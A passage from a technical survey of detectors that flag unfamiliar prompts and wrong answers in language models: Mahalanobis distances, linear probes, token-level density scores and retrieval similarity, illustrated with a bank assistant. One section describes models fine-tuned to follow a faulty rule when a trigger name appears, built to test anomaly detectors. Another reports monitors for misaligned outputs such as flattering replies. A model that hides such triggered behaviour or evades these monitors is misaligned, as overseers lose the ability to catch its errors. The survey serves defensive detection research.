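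Labels add almost nothing when the shift is large, such as from bank questions to another domain, but a detector needs them to be useful when the shift is small. In the experiment by Ren, Luo and colleagues with BBC articles, the trained classifier was hardly better than the Mahalanobis distance on chat dialogues, a large shift, but far better on CNN and Daily Mail articles, a small one.

Keeping 50 directions raises the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72 at a separation of 3, but only if those directions contain the shift. Fifty directions chosen at random would contain about 1% of *Δ*². Without unfamiliar examples, there is no way to check whether the kept directions contain the shift.

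When the assumptions fail, the distance can do much worse or much better. Estimating *S* from the bank's 5,000 questions would lower the AUROC at a separation of 20 from 0.999 to about 0.90. A difference in spread, which reversed some of Saghir's rankings, matters even more. If the unfamiliar prompts have 5% less variance than the familiar ones in every direction, the AUROC at a separation of 3 falls from 0.53 to about 0.06, and if they have 5% more, it rises to about 0.95. When the shift is small, the distance score mostly reflects differences in spread.

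The probe also does worse in practice, because it has to estimate its direction from examples. Suppose that the bank knows the familiar mean and the covariance exactly but has only *m* labelled unfamiliar prompts from which to estimate their mean. The AUROC is then about

Φ(*Δ*² / √(2*Δ*² + 2*D*/*m*))

At a separation of 3, this gives 0.67 with 20 labelled prompts, 0.82 with 100 and 0.95 with 600. A single labelled prompt gives 0.54, slightly more than the distance score does.

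### Probes for unanswerable questions

Lavi and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The task was to tell whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They used four datasets:

- SQuAD 2.0
- RepLiQA, whose questions concern newly written documents that are not on the web
- Natural Questions, which pairs real search queries with Wikipedia paragraphs
- MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs

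From each they drew 4,000 examples, half of them unanswerable, and used 1,200 for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

They computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer and every template token. To choose among these directions, they added each one to the model's hidden states during validation and measured how much it raised the probability that the reply would begin with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the training and validation examples together. The table gives recall, the share of unanswerable questions that each probe flagged, averaged over the four datasets.

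| Probe | Llama-3-8B, same dataset | Gemma-3-12B, same dataset | Average loss on datasets it was not trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.0% | 86.4% | 30.2 points |
| Difference of means | 83.6% | 81.9% | 7.4 points |

Logistic regression was slightly better on the dataset it came from and much worse elsewhere. One possible reason is that it can use any coordinate that helps separate the training examples, including those that reflect how that dataset was written. The difference of means has less freedom, and Lavi and colleagues also selected it for its effect on the model's behaviour. On MuSiQue, however, the logistic regressions trained on other datasets scored 8 to 12 points higher than the difference of means on F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

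Part of the loss comes from the threshold. The difference of means still separated answerable from unanswerable questions on new datasets, but the best threshold changed. After Lavi and colleagues reset it using each new dataset's validation examples, the F1 score averaged only 2.6 points below that of a direction derived from that dataset. They did not reset the threshold for logistic regression, so some of its 30-point loss might also be recoverable. Resetting a threshold requires labelled examples from the new dataset, but probably far fewer than training a probe from scratch.

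The directions also worked on questions with no passage, though less well. With a reset threshold, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. Without the reset, it was 46 to 57 on SelfAware and 36 to 46 on CREPE.

It is less clear what the direction represents. When Lavi and colleagues added it to the hidden states at high strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. Subtracting it cut abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction therefore controls the tendency to reply "unanswerable" whether or not the passage holds the answer. This may be why it transfers across datasets, since they all used the same instruction to abstain. Some of its apparent mistakes are errors in the data, as 26 of the 100 misclassified examples that the researchers checked by hand had the wrong label.

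These results allow a rough estimate of how well an untrained distance would do on such questions. In the idealised setting, a probe has an accuracy of Φ(*Δ*/2) on a balanced test set, where *Δ* is the separation between the classes. Logistic regression had an average F1 of 86.5% on Llama-3-8B, and treating this as an accuracy gives a separation of about 2.2. Allowing for the error from training on only 2,000 examples raises the estimate to about 3. At that separation, the Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of about 0.53. A difference in spread could move this figure a long way in either direction, but with the shift alone, the distance would do little better than chance.

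Lavi and colleagues took their logistic regression baseline from *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, which reached a more optimistic conclusion about transfer. That study trained a classifier on the last layer's vector at the first token of the model's reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. It reported that a classifier trained on one dataset could successfully classify questions from others. It used older models with 11 to 30 billion weights, so the disagreement may come from the models, the layer or the amount of data.

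The same study found that telling the models a question might be unanswerable raised the F1 score for detecting such questions by up to 80 points. Lavi and colleagues tested a similar instruction, and both probes did better than the instruction alone on the newer models they tested.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tried to find a predictor of answerability that generalizes better than a probe. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, and one might stand for answerability. Heindrich and colleagues used 2,000 SQuAD questions to search 131,000 features of Gemma 2 for the best single predictor of answerability, and compared it with a linear probe trained on the same data.

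On held-out SQuAD questions, the best features had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probe about 0.9. Both were inconsistent on four other datasets. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where a few features did considerably better, and the features did badly on yes/no questions. Combining several features improved the results on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

The training data mattered as much as the method. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on the yes/no questions instead, results on the other datasets were often much worse. That dataset contained only one kind of unanswerable question, made by pairing a question with the passage of a similar one. The model contained the information needed for the difficult datasets, since the team found good features when they searched with labels from those datasets. The search on SQuAD had not selected these features.

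### Predicting whether a probe transfers

Two probes can be compared by the cosine between their weight vectors. This treats all 4,096 coordinates alike, even though a probe's scores depend mostly on coordinates in which the data vary. Ying and colleagues use a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix *M* of the new data, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

similarity(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀ*Mv* / (√(*u*ᵀ*Mu*) √(*v*ᵀ*Mv*))

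This formula uses the covariance matrix itself because *u* and *v* are weights, not data points, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data.

Suppose a model has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes rank prompts almost identically, because nearly all the variation is in the first coordinate, where their weights agree. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, but their ordinary cosine is 0.

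To test the measure, Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and standard language tasks. For each pair of datasets, they compared the probe from one with a reference probe trained on half of the other, then measured the first probe's AUROC on the remaining half. Within each group of datasets, the weighted similarity predicted this AUROC almost linearly, explaining 94% to 99% of the variance in each of eight settings across three models and several layers. The ordinary cosine explained 6% to 72%.

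The Gaussian calculation accounts for most of this. A probe trained on one shift and applied to another has an AUROC of

Φ(*Δ* *c* / √2),

where *Δ* is the separation of the new groups and *c* is the weighted similarity between the old probe and the best probe for the new shift, computed with the covariance within the groups. If *c* is 1, the old probe is as good as a new one. If *c* is 0, it is no better than guessing, however large the new shift is. If *c* is negative, it ranks the new prompts backwards.

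This formula gives an S-shaped curve. Ying and colleagues got a straight line because they used the covariance of both groups together, including the gap between them, which bends the similarity by nearly the same amount. For well-separated groups, the AUROC is then roughly 0.5 + 0.56 × similarity, although the line flattens near 1.

Simplifying either the reference probe or *M* makes the match worse. On the truthfulness data, the share of variance explained fell from 98% to 79% when the reference probe was a difference of means, and to 44% when *M* contained only the variances. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage did not change the share.

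Computing the similarity requires labelled examples from the new task to train the reference probe, and anyone who has those examples can use that probe directly. The measure is more useful for explaining why a probe failed, or for showing which old probes are close to each other, than for predicting failures.

Ying and colleagues also report separations above 20 for every dataset they tested. At that separation, the distance works almost perfectly in the idealised table. Their figures are probably inflated, though, because they estimated each separation from half of a dataset, at most about 4,000 examples, while Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 coordinates.

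### Failures that nobody has labelled

The main argument for a distance score is that it can flag kinds of prompts nobody foresaw, because it responds to a shift in the activations in any direction. If the bank trained a probe on overdraft questions about the future, nothing in its training would make it react when a customer pastes in a tax return.

In the idealised setting, whether this advantage outweighs the noise from thousands of coordinates depends on the separation and the weighted similarity *c*. At a separation of 20, the distance beats an old probe if *c* is below about 0.21. At a separation of 3, *c* has to be below about 0.03, and then both detectors are close to guessing. The distance is therefore most useful for failures that are large and unlike the labelled ones, and neither method detects small, unforeseen failures well.

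Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on failures they had built into the models. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of a set of "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The reference set held only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used harder questions with other names, so a good detector had to ignore the change in difficulty and flag only the prompts that triggered the faulty rule.

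Averaged over the datasets, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral-7B and 0.741 on Llama-3.1-8B, and the local outlier factor reached 0.846 and 0.762. For Mistral-7B, Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would recognise the faulty answers. Its AUROC was only 0.642, so a distance score without labels did better than a probe trained on the wrong kind of labelled examples.

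The averages combine datasets with very different results. On arithmetic, the detectors for Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 0.9 or more. On questions about city populations and on sentiment, they averaged 0.494 and 0.528, although the model had learned to follow the faulty rule on those datasets. Most detectors succeeded and failed on the same datasets, so combining several distances would have added little.

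Johnston and colleagues found that the results depended on how well the two kinds of prompt separated in the activations, measured as the squared distance between the group means divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the variance were equal in all 4,096 directions, a ratio of 0.01 would mean a separation of about 6 and an expected AUROC of about 0.63. A ratio of 0.1 would mean a separation of about 20 and an AUROC of about 0.999. The real variances are far from equal, but the calculation roughly matches the range in which detectors began to work.

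Part of the detector's success in the original experiment probably came from detecting a name. In that version of the data, every correct example used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob. When Johnston and colleagues introduced more names, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral-7B did worse or no better on every dataset except one.

Unlabelled examples can help too. Johnston and colleagues rescaled the new prompts by the reference set's covariance, then looked for directions in which they varied more than the reference set. The resulting score reached 0.936 on Mistral-7B and 0.791 on Llama-3.1-8B. The bank could try something similar on its logs without labelling them, although unusual prompts may be too rare there to increase the variance noticeably.

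*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) compared distance scores with a linear probe on six models. The reference set held about 206,000 safe examples per model, and the unsafe examples were requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The detectors used the activation vector at the last token of the model's reply, so they work only after the model has answered. If the models refused many of the harmful requests, the detectors may partly have detected refusals.

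They also proposed two methods that turn the activations into sparse features and group the safe examples into clusters. The first measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre, using only the features that are most often active. The second measures how poorly a small network fitted to the nearest cluster reconstructs the activation. The table gives averages over the three kinds of unsafe text. Its last two columns show the share of unsafe examples each detector caught while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones.

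| Model | Linear probe, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Better of the two new methods, AUROC | Linear probe, caught | Mahalanobis, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.982 | 0.756 | 0.794 | 87.6% | 26.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.993 | 0.892 | 0.914 | 96.4% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 90.5% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 95.7% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.990 | 0.843 | 0.919 | 94.8% | 42.1% |
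| Gemma-4-26B | 0.983 | 0.901 | 0.904 | 94.2% | 64.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance did far better than the idealised calculation predicts. A probe AUROC of 0.972 implies a separation of about 2.7 and therefore a distance AUROC of about 0.52, but the distance reached 0.913 on Llama-3-8B. This is most likely because the safe and unsafe examples also differ in spread, which a linear probe can't use. The unsafe examples may also form several clusters in different directions, in which case no single direction would capture their full distance from the safe ones.

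Even so, the gap is large at a realistic threshold. On Llama-3-8B, the probe missed about one in ten unsafe examples, while the distance missed about six in ten. The new methods narrowed the gap only a little. Averaged over the five larger models, they reached 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.893 for the plain distance and 0.903 for a mixture of several Gaussians fitted to the ordinary activations. Chen, Kur and colleagues argue that a detector must exploit the sparse local structure of the activations, either by design or implicitly. But the simpler detectors scored nearly as well, so the results don't show that designing a detector around this structure is worth the effort.

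The probe was trained on labelled examples of unsafe text, and Chen, Kur and colleagues present it as an upper bound. They consider a gap of 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC reasonable, since the distance score doesn't require knowing in advance what the unsafe text will look like. We can't tell from these figures whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because that would require testing the probe on a kind of harm missing from its labels.

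Unfamiliar but harmless text was a serious problem for the distance score. Adding two new domains of harmless text to the safe test examples lowered the AUROC of the simpler distance method to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. Without further adjustment, the method wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless examples. The linear probe scored 0.953 to 0.981 on the same mixture. It detects harm specifically, so other kinds of difference affect it less.

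They then corrected the distance score using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the harmless new ones. Because the two kinds of example tended to fall into different clusters, they rescaled and shifted the score within each cluster. The AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, but the corrected method requires labelled examples of both kinds, so it loses the advantage of needing no labels.

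An operator can also run both detectors. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines guard models, which are language models trained to recognise bad outputs, with detectors of unfamiliar text. Adding a Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to a guard model built on Gemma-2-9B raised its average recall on misaligned outputs by 7 percentage points and improved recall on every test dataset except one. Perplexity responds to different things than the distance does, and worked well when many words of an output were improbable, as in flattering replies. The Mahalanobis distance used the guard model's activations, so an operator who already runs such a model can obtain it with little extra computation.

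## Distance scores that use labelled answers

A bank that has labels can also use them to improve a distance score instead of replacing it with a probe. It collects its assistant's answers to customer questions, marks each one right or wrong, and uses the marks to decide what to measure distance from and how much weight to give each layer. This score estimates whether an answer is wrong, which the bank usually cares about more than whether a prompt is unusual.

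### Scoring an answer token by token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested a method of this kind on eleven datasets in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025). They started with 408 to 5,000 training prompts for each dataset.

1. The model answers every prompt, and an automatic measure compares each answer with a reference answer.
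2. They keep only the correct answers and store the hidden state of every token in them, at every layer. On datasets with short or numerical answers, "correct" means an exact match. On the others, it means a score above 0.3 on AlignScore, which rates how well two texts agree on the facts.
3. They compute a mean *μ*ₗ and a covariance matrix *S*ₗ for each layer *l* from the stored tokens.
4. For a new answer with *T* tokens, they compute each token's squared Mahalanobis distance at each layer and average over the tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives 32 numbers, one per layer.
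5. They reduce the 32 numbers to 10 principal components, because distances at different layers are strongly correlated and a regression on correlated inputs tends to overfit.
6. They fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's quality from the 10 components.

The number for layer *l* in step 4 is

*u*ₗ = (1/*T*) Σᵢ (*h*ₗ(*t*ᵢ) − *μ*ₗ)ᵀ *S*ₗ⁻¹ (*h*ₗ(*t*ᵢ) − *μ*ₗ),

where *h*ₗ(*t*ᵢ) is the hidden state of the answer's *i*-th token. To avoid the bias in favour of reference data, they fit the means and covariances on one part of the training set and the regression on the rest. Then they re-estimate the means and covariances on the whole set.

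The method uses labels both to choose the reference tokens and to fit the regression. The regression can correct a score that ranks answers backwards. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, answers that accepted a false premise usually had smaller distances than good answers. If this happened at some layer, the regression could give that layer a negative weight, which a distance score computed without labels can't do.

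The score measures the generated answer, not just the prompt, so the bank can use it only after the model has written an answer, to decide whether to send it. The score may catch errors that a distance from familiar prompts would miss. For example, the question about 47 days of compound interest looks ordinary, and the model goes wrong only once it starts calculating.

Averaging the distances of an answer's tokens can make a single wrong token easier to detect than averaging their hidden states and measuring one distance. Suppose a 30-token answer contains one wrong figure, whose token lies 30 standard deviations from the mean in one direction, and the tokens are otherwise independent and Gaussian. With either method, the wrong token adds about 30 to the answer's squared distance. If the system averages the hidden states first, the squared distances of correct answers vary by about 90, which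 hides this increase. If it averages the distances, they vary by only about 17. Tokens in a real answer are not independent, so the advantage would be smaller.

Using tokens also provides more data for estimating the covariance matrix. If 5,000 correct answers have 30 tokens each, the bank has 150,000 vectors of 4,096 coordinates each, although tokens from the same answer add less information than tokens from separate answers. The drawback is memory use. The version with relative Mahalanobis distances needs two inverse matrices per layer, which take about 4.3 GB in total for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 16 GB for the model's weights in 16-bit format.

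### The prediction rejection ratio

Vazhentsev and colleagues measure how well a score ranks answers with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one rejects answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average quality of those that remain. The average of these values is the area under the rejection curve. The ratio compares it with the areas for a random ordering and for an ideal one, which rejects the worst answers first:

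PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for ideal order − area for random order)

A value of 1 means the ordering is ideal, 0 means it is no better than random, and a negative value means the score tends to reject good answers first.

Suppose the bank's assistant gives five answers. Sorted from least to most uncertain, they are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The share of right answers is 0.60 with all five, then 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as the system rejects the most uncertain answers one by one. These shares average 0.80. An ideal ordering gives 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.87. A random ordering averages 0.60. The PRR is (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.87 − 0.60), or about 0.75.

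Unlike AUROC, the ratio doesn't require right-or-wrong labels, so it also works with graded scores such as AlignScore or ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order.

### Results when the training data match the test data

The usual distances for whole answers, which average the hidden states first, did badly. On both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the plain, relative and robust versions had PRRs close to or below zero on most datasets. They were useful only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and even there they did not beat sequence probability, the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer.

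Scoring each token separately was better on every dataset except SamSum, a set of chat dialogues to summarise, where all versions did about equally well. Middle layers usually worked best. Fitting the mean and covariance to correct answers only, instead of to all answers, also helped, with the largest gains (0.2 to 0.3) on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

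The main comparison includes SAPLMA, a probe by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained it on statements labelled true or false. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on the middle layer's hidden states for their own datasets. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes SAPLMA as a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. The table gives PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B, based on accuracy for the last two datasets and AlignScore for the others. The last two columns use the relative distances, and the final one adds the sequence probability as an input to the regression.

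| Dataset | Sequence probability | SAPLMA | Distances only | Distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | −0.128 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 0.218 | 0.313 | 0.282 | 0.408 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.096 | 0.179 | −0.004 | 0.016 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | −0.011 | 0.155 | 0.213 | 0.202 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
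| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

Vazhentsev and colleagues ranked 14 methods on each of 16 combinations of dataset and quality measure. The version with distances and probability had the best mean rank, 2.94, compared with 5.50 for SAPLMA and 7.81 for sequence probability. These three methods came in the same order on Gemma-2-9B, with mean ranks of 3.31, 5.19 and 8.81.

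The distances alone beat SAPLMA in 13 of the 16 combinations and sequence probability in 10. Sequence probability was better on short factual answers, such as those in TriviaQA, and the distances were better on maths and most of the long answers, so it makes sense to combine them. The comparison with SAPLMA is not quite even, however, because SAPLMA did not get the sequence probability as an input.

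The regression has far fewer weights to fit than a probe on thousands of coordinates. With 200 to 500 training answers, few enough for a bank to label by hand, its results were only slightly worse than with 2,000 to 5,000, except on SamSum and MedQUAD.

The two combined scores added 5.3% and 7.6% to the time the model takes to generate its answers. Methods that sample several answers and compare them added 315% to 700%, while SAPLMA added 0.04%.

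A separate test involved finding false claims within longer texts generated by Mistral-7B. The distances alone had an AUROC of 0.647, and SAPLMA had 0.489. Claim-conditioned probability had 0.716, and combining it with the distances raised this to 0.750.

An independent comparison is less favourable to the distances. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared SAPLMA with the version that combines plain distances with sequence probability. Averaged over their datasets, SAPLMA had the higher AUROC on both Llama-3.2-3B (0.747 against 0.712) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.767 against 0.746), and they conclude that hidden states are more informative than Mahalanobis distances. Using plain instead of relative distances probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Vazhentsev and colleagues found the two about equally good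 on Llama-3.1-8B once they added the probability. Relative distances did help in most of Vazhentsev and colleagues' other tests, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found them better than plain ones in every test on open-weight models.

The results conflict most on MMLU. With the same combination of plain distances and probability on Llama-3.1-8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues report a PRR of 0.836, which is close to ideal, whereas Srey and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. The set-ups differed in that Vazhentsev and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, and Srey and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model. Neither result would necessarily hold for a bank's own prompts.

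### Leaving a dataset out of training

A bank that has labelled answers about cards and then launches a mortgage product needs to know how well its score works on mortgage questions, for which it has no labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a similar situation by training on 400 answers from each of ten datasets and testing on the eleventh. They report results for five of the left-out datasets.

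They also tested a hybrid of the distance score and the sequence probability. If an answer's distance score is below a threshold, the hybrid ranks the answer by its probability. Otherwise, it uses a weighted average of the answer's ranks on the two scores. They chose the threshold and the weight on the training data.

| Left-out dataset | Sequence probability | SAPLMA | Distances and probability, regression | Distances and probability, hybrid |
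|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, ROUGE-L | 0.452 | 0.241 | 0.207 | 0.413 |
| SamSum, AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.075 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.356 | 0.129 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.009 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.091 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | −0.097 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| Mean rank among 8 methods | 2.29 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 1.71 |

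SAPLMA's score fell to about zero or slightly above on most of the left-out datasets. Srey and colleagues found the same weakness in a classifier trained on the hidden states of Ministral-8B. On datasets it had not seen, its average AUROC fell by 0.217 to 0.494. They suggest that hidden states contain a lot of task-specific information, which makes it easy for a classifier to overfit.

The hybrid did best, and the regression that had ranked first now ranked behind sequence probability, which needs no training. On TruthfulQA, the regression's PRR fell from 0.353 to 0.122.

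This is only limited evidence that the distances themselves transfer, because no version in the test used distances alone. In five of the seven rows, the hybrid was within 0.04 of sequence probability. It may have performed similarly there because it falls back on the probability for answers with a low distance score.

On SciQ and MMLU, though, the hybrid's PRR was higher than that of sequence probability, by 0.062 and 0.365. This gain must come from the distances, because rejecting answers in order of probability can only give the PRR in the first column. But most of the gain is on MMLU, where Srey and colleagues found the distance method no better than chance even with matching training data. A bank that extends its assistant to a new topic would do better with the hybrid than the regression, but it should first compare the hybrid with sequence probability on a few hundred labelled answers.

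### Distance to correct answers minus distance to wrong ones

The methods so far measure distance only from correct answers. One can also fit a mean and covariance to the wrong answers and subtract the distance to them. This contrastive score is the relative Mahalanobis distance with wrong answers in place of the background set, so a high value means the answer is closer to the wrong answers than to the correct ones.

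If the two groups have the same covariance matrix *S*, the contrastive score reduces to a linear classifier, as the relative distance does. Its weights are 2*S*⁻¹(*μ*₋ − *μ*₊), where *μ*₊ is the mean of the correct answers and *μ*₋ the mean of the wrong ones. These weights are proportional to those of the best linear probe in the Gaussian comparison, so the score is as accurate as the probe on small shifts but can no longer flag answers unlike anything in the training data.

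Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the vectors for correct answers average (0, 0) while those for wrong answers average (10, 2). The contrastive score is then 0.2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5.

| New answer | Squared distance to correct answers | Squared distance to wrong answers | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 36 | 17 | 19 |
| (0, −6) | 36 | 65 | −29 |
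| (0, −60) | 3,600 | 3,845 | −245 |

The plain distance can't separate the first two answers, but the contrastive score marks one as probably wrong and the other as probably correct. However, the contrastive score also ranks the third answer as the most likely to be correct, even though that answer is extremely far from both groups. A system that uses a contrastive score should therefore also check the plain distance.

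If the correct and wrong answers have different covariance matrices, *S*₊ and *S*₋, the score keeps a quadratic term, *x*ᵀ(*S*₊⁻¹ − *S*₋⁻¹)*x*. The score can also use differences in spread, which a linear probe ignores, but it needs good estimates of both matrices.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, suggest that the linear part accounts for most of the performance. They ran factual and false texts from three datasets through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the results. A probe that used the difference between the two group means as its weights had an AUROC of 0.834. Multiplying the difference by the inverse of a shrunken covariance matrix, which gives the weights of the linear classifier above, raised the AUROC to 0.920. Regularised logistic regression reached 0.952, and none of the 12 alternative designs they tested did better.

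Removing the direction of the mean difference from the hidden states lowered the AUROC to 0.499. This doesn't rule out useful differences in spread, because a linear classifier can learn almost nothing from two groups with the same mean. The texts came from the datasets rather than the models, so the results may not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the contrastive score without human labels. The researchers prompt a language model (Claude in the main experiments) to write a truthful answer and an invented one for each question, and use another prompt to filter out poor examples. They then run the questions and answers through the model under test, take the last token's hidden state, and fit a mean and covariance to each group, keeping only the five directions in which that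 group varies most. Their formula subtracts the distance to the truthful answers from the distance to the invented ones, but they treat high values as a sign of hallucination, which would be correct only if the subtraction were reversed.

The contrastive score had an AUROC between 0.728 and 0.853 in 11 of 12 tests, which covered three models with about 7 billion weights and four question-answering datasets. The exception was the LLaMA model on CoQA, where the contrastive score had an AUROC of 0.579 and perplexity had 0.698. On TruthfulQA, asking the same model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.732 for the contrastive score.

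Using both groups of answers gave an AUROC 11.7% higher on average than using the truthful answers alone. On all four datasets, the contrastive score also beat a classifier trained directly on the same data. Li and colleagues had expected such classifiers to overfit, so this result may not generalise to other classifiers.

Cutting each covariance matrix to five directions makes it easy to estimate, which matters on TruthfulQA, where the training set had only about 610 questions. But it could also discard the signal. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the direction between the group means accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. Methods that keep the directions with the most variance had an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.926 for methods based on the mean difference. The generated labels are another risk, because instructions to invent "case studies, quotes, and statistics"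 may produce a recognisable style, and the score could partly measure that style instead of falsehood.

Some wrong answers may be impossible to detect with any of these scores. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that rely on much the same recall of knowledge as correct ones from those that don't. It measures how well each kind separates from correct answers in the hidden states with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The coefficient was 0.397 in a LLaMA model and 0.327 in a Mistral model for wrong answers that don't rely on this recall, but 0.002 and −0.001 for those that do. If the bank's assistant wrongly says that a replacement card takes five working days because this is true of most banks, its hidden states may look just like those of a correct answer.

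## Distance from a query to the document collection

Many assistants answer from a collection of documents as well as from what the language model learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the operator cuts the documents into chunks of up to a few hundred words, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too, finds the chunks with the closest vectors, and adds their text and the question to the language model's prompt.

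This search also produces a distance score. If *s*₁ is the cosine similarity between the question and the closest chunk, then 1 − *s*₁ is a nearest-neighbour distance with *k* = 1 and the document collection as the reference set. A bank whose assistant works from a help centre therefore gets a familiarity score without collecting customer questions or reading hidden states. The score also works with a closed language model, and new articles extend the reference set as soon as the bank adds them. But the bank wants to know whether the help centre contains the answer, and a similar chunk is only indirect evidence of that.

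### Signals in the list of scores

Suppose the bank also runs an assistant for its staff that works from a handbook. The handbook covers parental leave for employees but has nothing about contractors. The similarities below are invented, and the last column compares each question with 199 others that the handbook is known to answer.

| Question | Answer in the handbook | Five highest similarities | Mean | Gap, *s*₁ − *s*₅ | Known questions with a lower *s*₁ |
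|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many weeks of parental leave do employees get? | yes | 0.84, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 160 |
| How many weeks of parental leave do contractors get? | no | 0.79, 0.56, 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 130 |
| Can I carry over five days? | yes | 0.52, 0.47, 0.45, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 14 |
| What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult? | no | 0.24, 0.23, 0.23, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0 |

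The simplest signal is the highest similarity score, *s*₁. The mean of the top *k* scores depends less on a single chance match, but it lowers the score of a question whose answer appears in only one chunk. The gap between the first score and a later one indicates whether the search found one chunk that stands out or many that fit about equally well.

Many systems also compute a relevance score with a reranker, or cross-encoder, a second model that reads the question and one chunk together. The reranker can compare individual words in the two texts, which the embedding model, or bi-encoder, can't do because it encodes them separately. The reranker has to run once for every chunk it scores, so systems apply it only to the top few dozen.

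All the signals in the table flag the ibuprofen question, but none flags the contractor question, which differs from the employee question by one word and fits the same handbook chunk. The question about carrying over days, which the handbook answers, looks more suspicious than the contractor question on every measure, so any threshold that stopped the contractor question would stop that one too. If the contractor question gets through, the language model receives the passage about employees and might tell a contractor that it applies to them.

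Adding the sentence "This policy does not apply to contractors" to the handbook would make the question answerable. Adding it would barely change the chunk's vector, so the similarity would stay about the same, even though the right behaviour would change from declining to answering.

### Why a raw cosine has no fixed meaning

An embedding model for retrieval usually learns from pairs of a question and a matching passage. Training raises the probability of picking the right passage *d* for a question *q*,

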